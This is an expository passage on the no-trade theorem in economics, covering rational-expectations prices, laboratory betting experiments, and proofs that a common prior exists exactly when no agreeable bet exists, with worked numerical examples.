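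Suppose a claim that pays a dollar after a poor harvest costs 40 cents, and one that pays a dollar after a good harvest costs 60 cents. A report of blight has a 60% chance of appearing if the harvest will be poor and a 20% chance if it will be good, so it multiplies those prices by 0.6 and 0.2, giving 24 and 12 cents. Only the relative price matters, and it has tripled from 2:3 to 2:1. The optimist from the earlier example has not read the report, but he can see this change, so he triples his own odds of a poor harvest to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. He does not need to know what the other traders own, how much they dislike risk or what they believed before.

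There can be other equilibria, in which prices reveal less. Milgrom and Stokey prove that in these, too, the change in prices "swamps" each trader's own signal. A trader buys claims until the relative price of any two of them equals the ratio of her probabilities for the two outcomes, times the ratio of what an extra unit is worth to her in each. This is true both before and after the news. Since she has not traded in between, the value of an extra unit is the same both times. Dividing one equation by the other removes it and leaves

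(her new odds) ÷ (her old odds) = (new relative price) ÷ (old relative price).

A trader's own signal does not appear in the equation, so she can ignore that signal once she has seen the prices. This result requires every trader to be strictly risk-averse, have a smooth utility function and hold a positive amount of every good.

Earlier economists had argued that someone with private news could profit by trading on it at almost unchanged prices, because one person is small relative to the market. Milgrom and Stokey reply that a trader with new information is never small under rational expectations, since any attempt to use the information moves it into the price. They acknowledge that they have not explained why anyone would gather information that brings no profit, or how information gets into prices if the people who have it do not trade on it. They write that only a model of how prices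 form could settle these questions, and that their theorem would apply to every such model with rational expectations.

The economist David Glasner thinks Milgrom and Stokey should have drawn a different conclusion from their theorem. In *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, on the blog Uneasy Money, he argues that assuming rational expectations removes the need for a theory of price formation, because it means assuming every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. He would have accepted the theorem as proof that this assumption is absurd, since the theorem implies that private information is never valuable, which is plainly false. He also does not think traders can infer the news from a price change, because different causes can produce the same change.

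Glasner's last point is a serious problem for the results on prices. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, only news changes between the two rounds of trading, so news causes every price change. In a real market people's needs change too, so a rise in the price of wheat could be due to news of blight or to a new buyer. But the no-trade theorem does not depend on prices. It requires common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, which an analyst can check for directly. Glasner's objection is a good reason not to assume that a market produces this common knowledge on its own.

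### How real trade escapes the theorem

People trade a great deal, so at least one condition must fail in practice. Tirole lists four ways speculation can arise: traders may enjoy risk, have different priors, be irrational or ignore the price, or use the market to insure themselves.

People may still need insurance if markets are incomplete, meaning that they cannot buy claims on every fact that matters to them. A farmer who cannot insure her harvest may buy a contract that pays out when a weather service forecasts drought. The contract is a bet on a signal, and she would have no use for it if she were fully insured. Milgrom and Stokey note that such side bets can become attractive as imperfect substitutes for the missing claims.

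A trader who must buy or sell at any price gives the others a profit. In Tirole's example, the owners of a risky asset sell a fixed supply of it at any price. The buyers all have the same information and dislike risk, so they buy only at a discount to the expected value. If together they want 100 shares for each dollar of discount, and the owners sell 50 shares, the price settles 50 cents below the expected value. The buyers then expect to gain $25 in total, and the sellers expect to lose $25 compared with keeping the shares.

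Economists call people who accept such losses noise traders. They may need cash urgently or simply be mistaken. Their presence lets informed traders profit, because someone who accepts an offer may have no private information. Morris observes that the most cited models of financial markets all have to include a reason for trading other than information. He also argues that trading volumes are too large to explain without differences in belief, so he would relax the assumption of a common prior. His 1994 paper showed that only some differences in priors lead to trade.

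*Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem* (Lubensky and Smith, 2014) describes a market in which rational traders with the same prior still speculate, because trading is the only way to find out whether they are good at it. In the simplest version, each trader lives for two periods and has an even chance of being skilled. Skilled traders receive accurate signals about an asset, and unskilled traders receive noise. After trading once, they see how the asset turned out, and those whose signal was wrong leave the market.

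About 52% of the people in the market are therefore skilled, compared with 50% of newcomers, so a newcomer expects to lose slightly on her first trade. But if it goes well, she can trade again with better odds, and the value of that chance exactly offsets the expected loss. About 36% of the pairs with opposing signals trade. If the same people had only one period, nobody would trade, because they could not use what they learned from the first trade.

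Lubensky and Smith's traders learn about their own judgement from trading, as well as receiving the payments, so the bet no longer sums to zero in the sense the theorem requires. This explains their trading only if they have no cheaper way to learn, because a trader who could test her judgement by recording imaginary trades would not need to lose money on real ones.

Tirole also considers speculators who pay more for an asset than its dividends are worth to them because they hope to resell it. Such price bubbles can persist if traders look only one period ahead. If traders plan over the whole future, each must expect to sell at some point, but a finite group cannot all sell out to one another. The bubble therefore cannot exist, and the price equals the expected discounted value of the dividends.

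### Betting in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher can set the prior, remove insurance motives and make the bet zero-sum. If people still bet, the explanation must lie in how they reason. Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat designed a betting game of this kind in 2001, and Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, ran their own version with 74 students over 25 rounds. Four states are equally likely. Player 1 learns whether the state is in {A, B} or {C, D}, and player 2 learns whether it is in {A}, {B, C} or {D}. If both choose to bet, they receive these payments in cents:

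| State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either player declines, they play another game worth an average of 36 cents to each. Taken at face value, the bet is worth more than that in every cell with two states. Its average value is 37 cents to player 1 in both of her cells and 39 cents to player 2 in {B, C}.

The bet unravels as in Milgrom and Stokey's example. Player 2 refuses in A, so player 1 in {A, B} can win only if player 2 accepts in A by mistake, and she should refuse. Player 2 in {B, C} can then bet only in C, where he gets 15 cents, so he should refuse too. Player 1 in {C, D} can then bet only in D, where she gets 19 cents, so she should also refuse.

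Player 2 usually chose correctly when the outcome was certain, betting 5.5% of the time in A, where he was sure to lose, and 96.7% in D, where he was sure to win. In {B, C}, where refusing takes several steps of reasoning, he bet about 45% of the time. Experience reduced betting only slowly. Given how the others played, betting lost money on average everywhere except in D, but in {B, C} it lost less than a cent per round, so players had little reason to learn. The model that fitted the choices best combined random error with a tendency to underestimate how carefully other people choose.

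In the original experiment by Sonsino and his colleagues, about 20% of players in the role of player 2 bet in early rounds when they were certain to lose, and about 20% declined when they were certain to win. Rogers and colleagues suggest low stakes as one cause, since each decision was worth about 2.4 US cents. Ylva Søvik replicated the game and also found that people continued to bet. Refusing is sometimes only weakly better than betting, because someone who is sure that the other player will refuse loses nothing by saying yes. For this reason, Søvik's *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (2009) compared two versions of such a game.

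Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, found high rates of betting even in negative-sum games where neither shallow reasoning nor a dislike of losses would lead people to bet. Stopping after one or two steps of thought therefore cannot fully explain why people bet.

In *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014) hid the payoffs in three-state games and tracked players' attention by recording which payoffs they uncovered with a mouse. Players often failed to look at payoffs they needed to work out the equilibrium choice, and raising the stakes made little difference. In a 2009 version of the study, players moved only modestly towards equilibrium over 40 trials.

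Bargaining over an asset produces similar results. In *No trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey let a seller and a buyer each see one of two signals that together determined the asset's value to both. The pairs should never have traded, but they did between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on the trading procedure and on how the signals determined the value. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (2011), trade fell closer to zero as the signals about the asset became less noisy.

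The most direct evidence on why people trade comes from Magnani and Oprea's *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* (2026). They gave 250 online participants either a red or a blue item and matched each with someone who had the other colour. One colour, chosen at random, was worth $10 and the other $2. Each participant received a clue about which colour was worth more, with a 70% chance of being right. If both agreed to swap, each paid a $2 fee. Since the two items were equally risky, nobody could reduce their risk by trading.

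A participant whose clue points to the other item may think she gains by swapping. Based on her clue alone, the other item is worth $7.60 on average and her own $4.40, so she expects to gain $1.20 after the fee. But if her partner also agrees only when his clue favours her item, they swap only when their clues conflict. Conflicting clues cancel out, so the items are worth the same on average and each person loses the $2 fee.

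In this situation, 66% of participants agreed to swap. When Magnani and Oprea showed participants both clues, so that they no longer had to infer the partner's clue from his willingness to trade, the rate fell to 32%. Only 10–20% agreed to swap when their own clue favoured the item they already had, which is hard to explain except as random error. Magnani and Oprea estimate that 33–54% of participants ignored what the partner's willingness to trade implied. The results hardly changed when they excluded participants who thought poorly of their partner's intelligence. Participants who scored well on cognitive tests traded more.

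These participants all had the same prior because the researchers told them the probabilities. An analyst who saw only the swaps might have concluded that their priors differed. To treat trades as evidence of different priors, she would also have to show that people had considered why the other side was willing to deal. The betting tests in the rest of the literature avoid this problem by calculating from people's stated types which bets they should accept.

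## Looking for a common prior or a bet

Aumann's check did not reveal the problem in the altered five-box example because it tests one event at a time. An analyst can detect such problems by considering bets whose payments vary from state to state. In a model with finitely many states, a common prior exists if and only if there is no agreeable bet, meaning a bet from which every person expects a strictly positive gain in every state.

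Other people can use simple arithmetic to verify a common prior, by conditioning it on each cell, or a bet, by calculating each type's expected gain.

In the altered five-box example, person 2 considers box 1 twice as likely as box 2 in his cell {1, 2}. All other types give equal probability to the boxes in their cells. Suppose person 1 receives $7 from person 2 if the coin is in box 2 and $1 if it is in box 4, and pays him $4 if it is in box 1 and $2 if it is in box 3. She expects to gain a third of a dollar in {1, 2, 3} and half a dollar in {4, 5}. He expects to gain a third of a dollar in each of his cells. This bet proves that they have no common prior.

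### Why a common prior rules out an agreeable bet

If a group has a common prior p, no bet can be agreeable. Under p, the group's expected payments from any bet sum to zero. Each person's expected payment is the average of her types' expected gains, weighted by the probabilities of their cells. If a bet were agreeable, every type would expect a positive gain, so every person's expected payment would be positive and the sum could not be zero.

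The argument still works if p gives some cells probability zero, because each person's weights sum to 1, so at least one of them is positive. But it does not rule out a bet from which only a type with prior probability zero expects to gain and every other type expects to break even.

### Two people: separating their priors

The converse is harder to prove, because one must show that a bet exists whenever there is no common prior. Samet proved it with geometry. A probability distribution over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. With four states it is a point in a pyramid, and so on. A person's priors are the weighted averages of her types, so someone with two types has a line segment of priors, and someone with three has a triangle. These sets are convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their points. A common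 prior is a point in both people's sets.

If the two sets have no point in common, the separation theorem for convex sets guarantees that a flat surface can pass between them without touching either. In algebraic terms, there is a number g for each state, and a single number c, such that

expected value of g under x > c > expected value of g under y

for every prior x of person 1 and every prior y of person 2.

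We can think of g as the value of an asset in each state and c as its price. Each type is itself a prior, so in every state person 1 expects the asset to be worth more than c and person 2 expects it to be worth less. Person 1 should therefore buy the asset from person 2. She receives g − c, he receives c − g, and both expect to gain, whatever they have learned. This completes the proof for two people.

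Aumann's check covers only assets that are worth 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. Bonanno and Nehring discuss an example by the economist Faruk Gul that needs a more general asset. Person 1 knows whether it is raining. Person 2 does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Whether or not it is raining, Person 1 thinks Person 2 is equally likely to hold either figure. All of this is common knowledge.

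These beliefs are inconsistent because person 1 doesn't treat person 2's figure as evidence about the weather. If both people's beliefs came from one prior, rain would be more common when he said 0.5 than when he said 0.4. Person 1 should then expect to hear 0.5 more often when it is raining than when it is dry, but she gives the two figures even odds in both cases. The inconsistency doesn't produce a commonly known disagreement about any event, because both people's probabilities are common knowledge only for events that are certain or impossible.

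Bonanno and Nehring give an asset that person 1 always expects to be worth 0.11 and person 2 always expects to be worth 0.12. If he buys it from her at 0.115, and we multiply everything by 200, she receives these payments in dollars:

| | Person 2 gives rain probability 0.4 | Person 2 gives rain probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 23 | −21 |
| Dry | −17 | 19 |

Person 1 expects to gain a dollar whether it is raining or dry. Person 2 also expects to gain a dollar, whichever figure he has in mind.

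### An example with four states

Hellman and Pintér give a smaller example where we can find the bet by hand. Person 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4} and gives even odds to the two states in each. Person 2 has the cells {1, 4} and {2, 3}. He gives even odds to states 1 and 4, but in the cell {2, 3} he is certain that the state is 2.

A common prior would have to give state 3 probability zero, because person 2 never considers it possible. State 4 would then have probability zero too, because person 1 considers states 3 and 4 equally likely. So would state 1, because person 2 considers it as likely as state 4, and state 2, because person 1 considers it as likely as state 1. Every state would then have probability zero, so there is no common prior.

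Aumann's check does not detect this. The meet has a single cell containing all four states, so a person's probability for an event is common knowledge only if it is the same in both of her cells. In {2, 3}, person 2 gives every event probability 0 or 1. He gives the same probability in {1, 4} only for {3}, {1, 2, 4} and the two trivial events, the empty set and the set of all states. Person 1 gives {3} probability 0 in one cell and 1/2 in the other, and {1, 2, 4} probability 1 in one cell and 1/2 in the other. Both people's probabilities are therefore common knowledge only for the trivial events, on which they agree.

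To find the bet, let f₁, f₂, f₃ and f₄ be the payments from person 2 to person 1 in the four states. Person 1 expects to gain in both of her cells if f₁ + f₂ > 0 and f₃ + f₄ > 0. Person 2 expects to gain in {1, 4} if f₁ + f₄ < 0, and in {2, 3} if f₂ < 0. We can combine all four conditions into one chain:

f₃ > −f₄ > f₁ > −f₂ > 0.

The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 satisfy it. They give Hellman and Pintér's bet, in which person 1 wins $2 in state 1 and $4 in state 3, and loses $1 in state 2 and $3 in state 4.

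| Person | Cell | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | (2 − 1)/2 = $0.50 |
| 1 | {3, 4} | (4 − 3)/2 = $0.50 |
| 2 | {1, 4} | (−2 + 3)/2 = $0.50 |
| 2 | {2, 3} | $1.00 |

Now suppose person 2 gives states 2 and 3 even odds as well. The uniform distribution produces all four types, and it is the only common prior. Person 2's condition for gaining in {2, 3} becomes f₂ + f₃ < 0, so −f₂ must be greater than f₃. The chain turns into a circle:

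f₃ > −f₄ > f₁ > −f₂ > f₃.

An agreeable bet would require a number to be greater than itself, so none exists. In the original version, person 2 is willing to promise any sum in state 3 because he is certain he will never have to pay it.

### More than two people

Checking people two at a time is not enough. Suppose there are three states and three people, each of whom can identify one state but cannot distinguish between the other two. Person 1 considers states 1 and 2 equally likely when she cannot tell them apart. Person 2 considers states 2 and 3 equally likely. Person 3 considers state 1 twice as likely as state 3.

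Any two of them have a common prior. It is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for persons 1 and 2, (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) for persons 1 and 3, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for persons 2 and 3. No two of them can therefore find an agreeable bet between themselves. But all three have no common prior, because persons 1 and 2 require the states to be equally likely and person 3 does not. The theorem implies that the three of them can find a bet together, and this one works:

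| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | −14 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | −17 |

Each person expects to gain $1 in every state. For example, when person 3 cannot tell whether the state is 1 or 3, he expects 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 17 = 1.

Samet's proof for n people applies the separation theorem to two sets of lists, where each list gives one distribution per person. The first set contains every list in which each person's distribution is one of her own priors. The second contains every list in which all the distributions are the same. A common prior exists exactly when the two sets overlap. If they don't, we can build a bet in four steps.

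1. Separate the two sets. This gives a provisional payment for each person in each state. If we choose any prior for each person and add up the expected payments, the total is positive. If we instead use one distribution for everybody, the total is negative. The separation theorem allows any dividing number between the two totals, but we can make it zero by subtracting an equal share of it from each person's payments.
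2. Make the payments sum to zero. Using a distribution that is certain of one state, we see that the provisional payments sum to a negative number in that state. Raise somebody's payment until the sum is zero, and do the same for every other state. This cannot lower anybody's expected payment.
3. Find each person's lowest expected gain over all her types. The sum of these figures is positive, although some of them may be negative.
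4. Share out the gains with fixed side payments that do not depend on the state. Each person receives the average of the lowest gains minus her own lowest gain. The side payments sum to zero, and everybody now expects to gain at least the average.

If the lowest gains of three people were $5, −$1 and −$1, the average would be $1. The first person would pay $4, the others would receive $2 each, and everyone would expect to gain at least $1.

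Bonanno and Nehring think the theorem is harder to interpret for three or more people. When two people bet, they disagree about the value of one asset. In a three-person bet everyone holds a different contract, so there may be no single quantity they disagree about. The theorem still correctly determines whether a common prior exists, but it is less clear why people who have no earlier stage in common should see such a bet as a sign of inconsistency.

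### Solving the equations

A computer can run the test by solving linear equations. The unknowns are the prior probability of each state and a weight for each type, and none can be negative. For each person and state, the state's prior probability must equal the weight of the person's type in that state times the probability that type assigns to the state. Each person's weights must sum to 1.

In the four-state example, let a be the weight of person 1's type in {1, 2} and b the weight of person 2's type in {1, 4}. Each state's prior probability must satisfy both people's equations:

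- State 1: a/2 = b/2
- State 2: a/2 = 1 − b
- State 3: (1 − a)/2 = 0
- State 4: (1 − a)/2 = b/2

The equation for state 3 gives a = 1. The equation for state 4 then gives b = 0, and the equation for state 1 becomes 1/2 = 0, which is impossible. If person 2 instead gives states 2 and 3 even odds, his side of the equations for those states becomes (1 − b)/2. The solution is then a = b = 1/2, and each state has probability 1/4.

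When there is no solution, we can recover the bet with a result that Gyula Farkas published in 1902. According to Farkas's lemma, if a system of linear equations has no solution in non-negative numbers, then multiplying each equation by a suitable number and adding them all up gives an obvious contradiction. In our system the multipliers are payments. Write each equation as

weight × probability given by the type − prior probability of the state = 0,

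and multiply it by that person's payment in that state. When we add the equations, the prior probabilities cancel, because the payments in each state sum to zero. What remains is the sum of each type's weight times its expected gain, which must equal zero. With the bet (2, −1, 4, −3), the four-state example gives

a/2 + (1 − a)/2 + b/2 + (1 − b) = 0.

This is impossible because the weights are not negative and the gains are positive. Conversely, Morris notes that if we search for a bet and none exists, the multipliers on the condition that payments sum to zero give the common prior once we scale them to sum to 1.

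For larger models, standard linear programming software can solve the problem. It chooses the payments to make m as large as possible, subject to three conditions: every type expects to gain at least m, the payments in each state sum to zero, and nobody pays or receives more than a dollar. There is a common prior if the largest m is zero, and if it is positive, the software has found an agreeable bet.

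The size of m also indicates how serious the inconsistency is. In the four-state example, the best bet pays person 1 in the proportions (3, −1, 7, −5) and guarantees everyone an expected gain of 14 cents for each dollar of the largest payment. If person 2 instead gave state 3 probability 0.49 and state 2 probability 0.51, there would still be no common prior, but the best bet would guarantee only about half a cent per dollar. Since a person who reports 0.49 may be unsure of the second decimal place, an analyst should check whether rounding alone could produce a gain as large as the one she found.

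### Building the bet step by step

Farkas's lemma and the separation theorem guarantee that a bet exists, but they do not show which beliefs conflict. Hellman (2013), in *Countable spaces and common priors*, gives a proof for finite models that does not use either of them and constructs the prior or the bet directly. The worked example there has the same cells as the four-state example, with different probabilities:

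| Person | Cell | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1/8 and 7/8 |
| 2 | {2, 3} | 1/4 and 3/4 |
| 1 | {3, 4} | 1/5 and 4/5 |
| 2 | {1, 4} | 1/2 and 1/2 |

To look for a common prior, we can give state 1 a weight of 1. Person 1 considers state 2 seven times as likely as state 1, so its weight is 7. Person 2 considers state 3 three times as likely as state 2, so its weight is 21. Person 1 considers state 4 four times as likely as state 3, so its weight is 84. But person 2 considers states 1 and 4 equally likely, so the weight of state 4 would also have to be 1, and there is no common prior. If the two weights for state 4 had matched, we could have divided all the weights by their sum to get the common prior.

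Since they do not match, we can build a bet by going round the same loop. Suppose person 1 pays $21 in state 1.

- In {1, 2}, person 1 would break even if she received $3 in state 2, which she considers seven times as likely. Person 2 pays her $6.
- In {2, 3}, person 2 would break even if he received $2 in state 3, which he considers three times as likely. Person 1 pays him $6.
- In {3, 4}, person 1 would break even if she received $1.50 in state 4. Person 2 pays her $2.
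- In {1, 4}, person 2 loses $2 in state 4 but receives $21 in state 1, which is equally likely.

Both people expect to gain in both of their cells. The break-even payment would shrink by a factor of 84 on the way round the loop, which leaves plenty of room to pay everybody more than the break-even amount. (Hellman's article attaches the payments for states 3 and 4 to the wrong states, which would leave person 1 expecting a loss in {3, 4}.)

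A larger model may have states outside the loop, which Hellman adds to the bet one at a time. Each new state must share some person's cell with a state already in the bet, so that person already expects to gain in that cell. In the new state, that person pays an amount small enough to keep the expected gain positive, and the other people divide the money. Repeating this step extends the bet to every state reachable from the loop.

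The loop method needs another step when one person rules out a state that someone else considers possible, as person 2 rules out state 3 in Hellman and Pintér's example. Anyone who rules out a state can agree to pay money there without expecting to lose anything. Suppose person 2 pays $8 in state 3. Person 1 can then pay $4 in state 4 and still expect to gain in {3, 4}. Because of that payment, person 2 can pay $2 in state 1 and still expect to gain in {1, 4}. Person 1 can then pay $1 in state 2 and still expect to gain in {1, 2}, which gives person 2 an expected gain in {2, 3}. The result is another agreeable bet, (2, −1, 8, −4).

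Before it builds a bet, the algorithm looks for a self-contained group of states for which the weights match. A group is self-contained if everyone in it gives positive probability to each of its states and probability zero to all others. One self-contained group with matching weights is enough for a common prior, which gives probability zero to every state outside the group. An agreeable bet exists only if no self-contained group has matching weights.

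### Who proved the theorem

Morris proved a version of the theorem in his 1991 doctoral thesis at Yale, using Farkas's lemma. He published it as part of a lemma in the appendix of *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994). He later wrote that he had "foolishly" attached little importance to it because it seemed straightforward. His version requires the common prior to give every type positive probability, so it rules out a wider range of bets.

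Yossi Feinberg, a student of Aumann's, proved the theorem without knowing of Morris's result. He wanted to describe a common prior only in terms of what people believe now. *A Converse to the Agreement Theorem* (Feinberg, 1995) contained an example showing that the theorem does not hold for every infinite model. The published version, *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (Feinberg, 2000), gives a compactness condition under which it holds.

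Feinberg's proof used John von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games. One way to see the connection is to imagine a game in which a designer picks a bet with no payment above a dollar, and an opponent picks one type of one person. The designer wins whatever that type expects to gain. She can guarantee a positive amount only if an agreeable bet exists. If none exists, the minimax theorem implies that the opponent can choose types at random so that no bet wins the designer anything on average.

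For each state, the chance that the opponent picks the type a person has in that state, multiplied by the probability that type gives the state, must be the same for every person. If this product were higher for person 1 than for person 2 in some state, the designer could win on average with a bet that moves a dollar from person 2 to person 1 in that state. The shared products, scaled to sum to 1 across states, are a common prior.

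Bonanno and Nehring proved the two-person case in 1996 with the separation theorem. They defined agreement as having no commonly known disagreement about any aspect of people's beliefs, including probabilities, expected values and best choices. They showed that it is enough to check whether each person expects a given asset to be worth at least zero. Their version also allows people to be certain of things that are false.

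Morris recalls that Samet found the proofs by Morris and Feinberg mysterious and wanted to understand them better. Samet's paper is three pages long and credits both with the result. Morris considers a 1990 paper by Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle the closest precursor to his own work. It studied games in which the players' behaviour gives an outside observer no opportunity for a sure profit, and Morris thinks it implicitly contained the theorem.

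## Choosing how strict the test should be

Two people can pass the basic test even though they openly disagree in half of the states. Hellman and Pintér give an example with four states. Both people know only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. In {1, 2}, both give the two states even odds. In {3, 4}, person 1 again gives even odds, but person 2 is certain that the state is 3.

The distribution (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) is a common prior. It yields both people's types in {1, 2} and imposes no condition in {3, 4}, which has probability zero. There is therefore no agreeable bet. Both people would have to expect to gain from such a bet in {1, 2}, but they have the same beliefs there, so whatever one expects to win the other expects to lose.

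In states 3 and 4, however, it is common knowledge that person 1 gives state 3 probability 1/2 and person 2 gives it probability 1. Suppose person 1 pays person 2 $1 in state 3, person 2 pays her $2 in state 4, and no money moves in states 1 and 2, so her payments are (0, 0, −1, 2). In either of states 3 and 4, she expects to gain 50 cents and he expects to gain a dollar.

Whether these two people have consistent beliefs depends on what we require of a common prior. Hellman and Pintér distinguish three versions. One of them uses the idea of a common certainty component, or component for short. This is a set of states such that, in each of its states, everyone gives the set probability 1. A finite model always has either the prior or the bet in a given row of this table, and never both:

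| Prior | Requirement | Matching bet | What people expect from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | It is a prior for every person | Agreeable | Everyone expects to gain in every state |
| Universal common prior | It also gives every component positive probability | Weakly agreeable | Everyone expects to gain in every state of some component |
| Common prior with full support | It also gives every type of every person positive probability | Acceptable | Nobody expects a loss in any state, and somebody expects a gain in some state |

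Samet and Feinberg used the version in the first row, and Morris used the one in the last. Hellman and Pintér (2026) point out in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* that the literature has followed both, usually under the same name, so readers have to check which one an author means. For example, Hellman wrote in 2013 that a finite model has a common prior exactly when there is no state in which a bet is commonly known to attract everyone. The four-state example contradicts this unless "common prior" means a universal one.

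### Testing each component

We can treat each component as a separate small model, because nobody in it gives any probability to states outside it. In the four-state example, the components are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and all four states together. {1, 2} has a common prior, but {3, 4} does not.

A group passes the basic test if at least one component passes, since a common prior can give probability zero to every state outside that component. A universal common prior exists if and only if every component passes. Conditioning a universal common prior on any component gives a common prior for that component. Conversely, if every component has a common prior, averaging them with a positive weight on each gives a universal common prior.

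The theorem for weakly agreeable bets follows from the basic theorem. If there is no universal common prior, some component has no common prior of its own, so it has an agreeable bet. Setting the payments to zero outside that component makes the bet weakly agreeable in the whole model. If a universal common prior exists, every component has a common prior, so none can have an agreeable bet.

Components can be smaller than the cells of the meet, because people can be certain of things they do not know. In states 2 and 3 of Yang and Brandenburger's example, Alice is certain of state 2 and Bob is certain of state 3, so {2, 3} is a component, although it is only part of a cell of the meet. The only common prior puts all its probability on state 4. It gives the whole cell probability 1, so checking only the meet would reveal no problem. But it gives {2, 3} probability zero, so it is not universal,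 and in those states Alice would happily bet a dollar on state 2 and Bob a dollar on state 3.

### A type with probability zero

A universal common prior can still leave out some of the people's possible beliefs. Another of Hellman and Pintér's examples has four states and two people, Anne and Ben:

| Person | Cell | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | {1} | 1 |
| Anne | {2, 3} | 1/2 and 1/2 |
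| Anne | {4} | 1 |
| Ben | {1, 2} | 1 and 0 |
| Ben | {3, 4} | 0 and 1 |

Ben is always certain either that the state is 1 or that it is 4, so every common prior must give states 2 and 3 probability zero. Any distribution that does so is a common prior. The distribution (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) is universal, because every component contains state 1 or state 4. However, no common prior gives positive probability to Anne's type in {2, 3}.

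No bet is weakly agreeable, since Anne and Ben agree completely in states 1 and 4 and every component includes one of those states. But suppose Ben promises to pay Anne a dollar in states 2 and 3, so she receives (0, 1, 1, 0). Ben expects to lose nothing, because he is certain he will never have to pay. Anne expects to gain a dollar in states 2 and 3 and nothing in the others. The bet is acceptable, so there is no common prior with full support.

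Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, requires a common prior to give every cell positive probability. Otherwise, a prior can be consistent with people's beliefs even though it doesn't generate them. For example, the prior (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) gives {2, 3} zero probability, so it is consistent with any type Anne could have there. She could not have arrived at her even odds by conditioning this prior on what she learned.

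This requirement implies that if a type gives a state positive probability, everyone else's type in that state must also give it positive probability. An analyst can check this quickly. Anne's type gives state 2 probability 1/2 while Ben's type in state 2 gives it zero, so they fail the check. Passing does not guarantee a common prior, since two people who give different odds to the same two states would also pass.

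### How the three versions are related

A common prior with full support is always universal. At any state in a component, each person's type gives that component probability 1. The prior gives the person's cell positive probability, all of which must fall inside the component, so the component has positive probability. A universal common prior is a common prior by definition. The examples show that a common prior need not be universal, and that a universal common prior need not have full support.

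The implications between the bets run in the opposite order. An agreeable bet is weakly agreeable, because the set of all states is a component. A weakly agreeable bet becomes acceptable once we cancel its payments outside the component where everyone expects to gain. Anyone whose cell overlaps the component is certain the state is inside it, so she still expects to gain. Anyone else gives the component probability zero, so she now expects neither a gain nor a loss.

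Hellman and Pintér state that every weakly agreeable bet is acceptable, but this is not true without the cancellation. In their first example, both people find the bet (1, 0, −1, 2) attractive in {3, 4}, but person 2 would expect to lose 50 cents in {1, 2}.

### Touching sets and overlapping sets

The averaging argument from the basic theorem also shows that if an acceptable bet exists, no common prior has full support. If nobody expects a loss, each person's average gain is at least zero. A common prior with full support gives positive weight to the type that expects a gain, so that person's average is positive and the averages cannot sum to zero.

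The converse uses the segments and triangles from the basic proof. The priors that give positive weight to all of a person's types form the relative interior of her set, which is the segment without its endpoints or the triangle without its edges. A common prior with full support is a point in everyone's relative interior.

In the first example, person 1's priors are the segment from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2), and person 2's are the segment from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). The segments meet only at their shared endpoint. Anne's priors form a triangle, and Ben's are one of its edges. In both cases the sets meet, but their relative interiors do not.

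The basic theorem uses strong separation, which requires a gap between the two sets. Sets that touch cannot be strongly separated, but they may still be properly separated, meaning that a flat surface can pass between them without containing both sets. The surface may touch one or both of them. In a model with finitely many states, two convex sets can be properly separated exactly when their relative interiors do not meet.

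If the relative interiors of two people's prior sets do not meet, proper separation gives a value g for each state and a price c. The expected value of g is at least c under every prior of person 1, at most c under every prior of person 2, and not exactly c under at least one of these priors. Suppose person 1 buys g from person 2 at the price c. Nobody expects a loss, because each type is itself a prior. Some type expects a gain, because every prior is an average of types, and if g had an expected value of exactly c for every type, it would also have that expected value under every prior. The purchase is therefore an acceptable bet.

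Anne and Ben's bet has this form. Its expected value is zero everywhere on the edge that makes up Ben's priors, and a dollar at the opposite corner, which is Anne's type in {2, 3}. Hellman and Pintér extend the proof to more people by separating lists of distributions, as Samet did for the basic theorem. With infinitely many states, the overlap of the prior sets no longer determines whether such a bet exists.

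### Which version to use

An agreeable bet is the strongest evidence of inconsistency, because it shows that people's beliefs conflict in every component, or commonly known part, of the model. The absence of one guarantees only that some component has a common prior, and the actual state may lie outside that component. To apply Aumann's theorem to a particular group of people, an analyst needs a common prior that gives their actual situation positive probability. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) therefore defines the common prior assumption to require positive probability on every component, and credits Joseph Halpern with showing that Aumann's result needs this condition.

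If the analyst knows the actual state, she can limit the test to the part of the model that matters there. Bonanno and Nehring collect the states that somebody considers possible at the actual state, then the states that somebody considers possible at those, and so on. They then check whether some prior gives this collection positive probability and yields the types inside it. In the first example, the two people pass if the actual state is 1 or 2 and fail if it is 3 or 4.

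Even this condition can accept people who are certain of opposite things. In one of Bonanno and Nehring's examples, a game theorist knows that his name is spelled Harsanyi. Another person is certain that it is spelled Harsaniy and that they both take this for granted. A prior that gives the wrong spelling probability one meets the condition, because it gives the game theorist's actual type probability zero. It is even a universal common prior. But the other person expects to lose nothing by promising him a dollar if the name is spelled Harsanyi. This bet is acceptable, so there is no common prior with full support.

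Bonanno and Nehring consider the weaker condition insufficient for some important results in game theory, such as Aumann's 1987 theorem about how rational players with a common prior behave. They define a stronger one, which also requires that nobody is mistaken in the actual state, that everyone believes this, that everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on.

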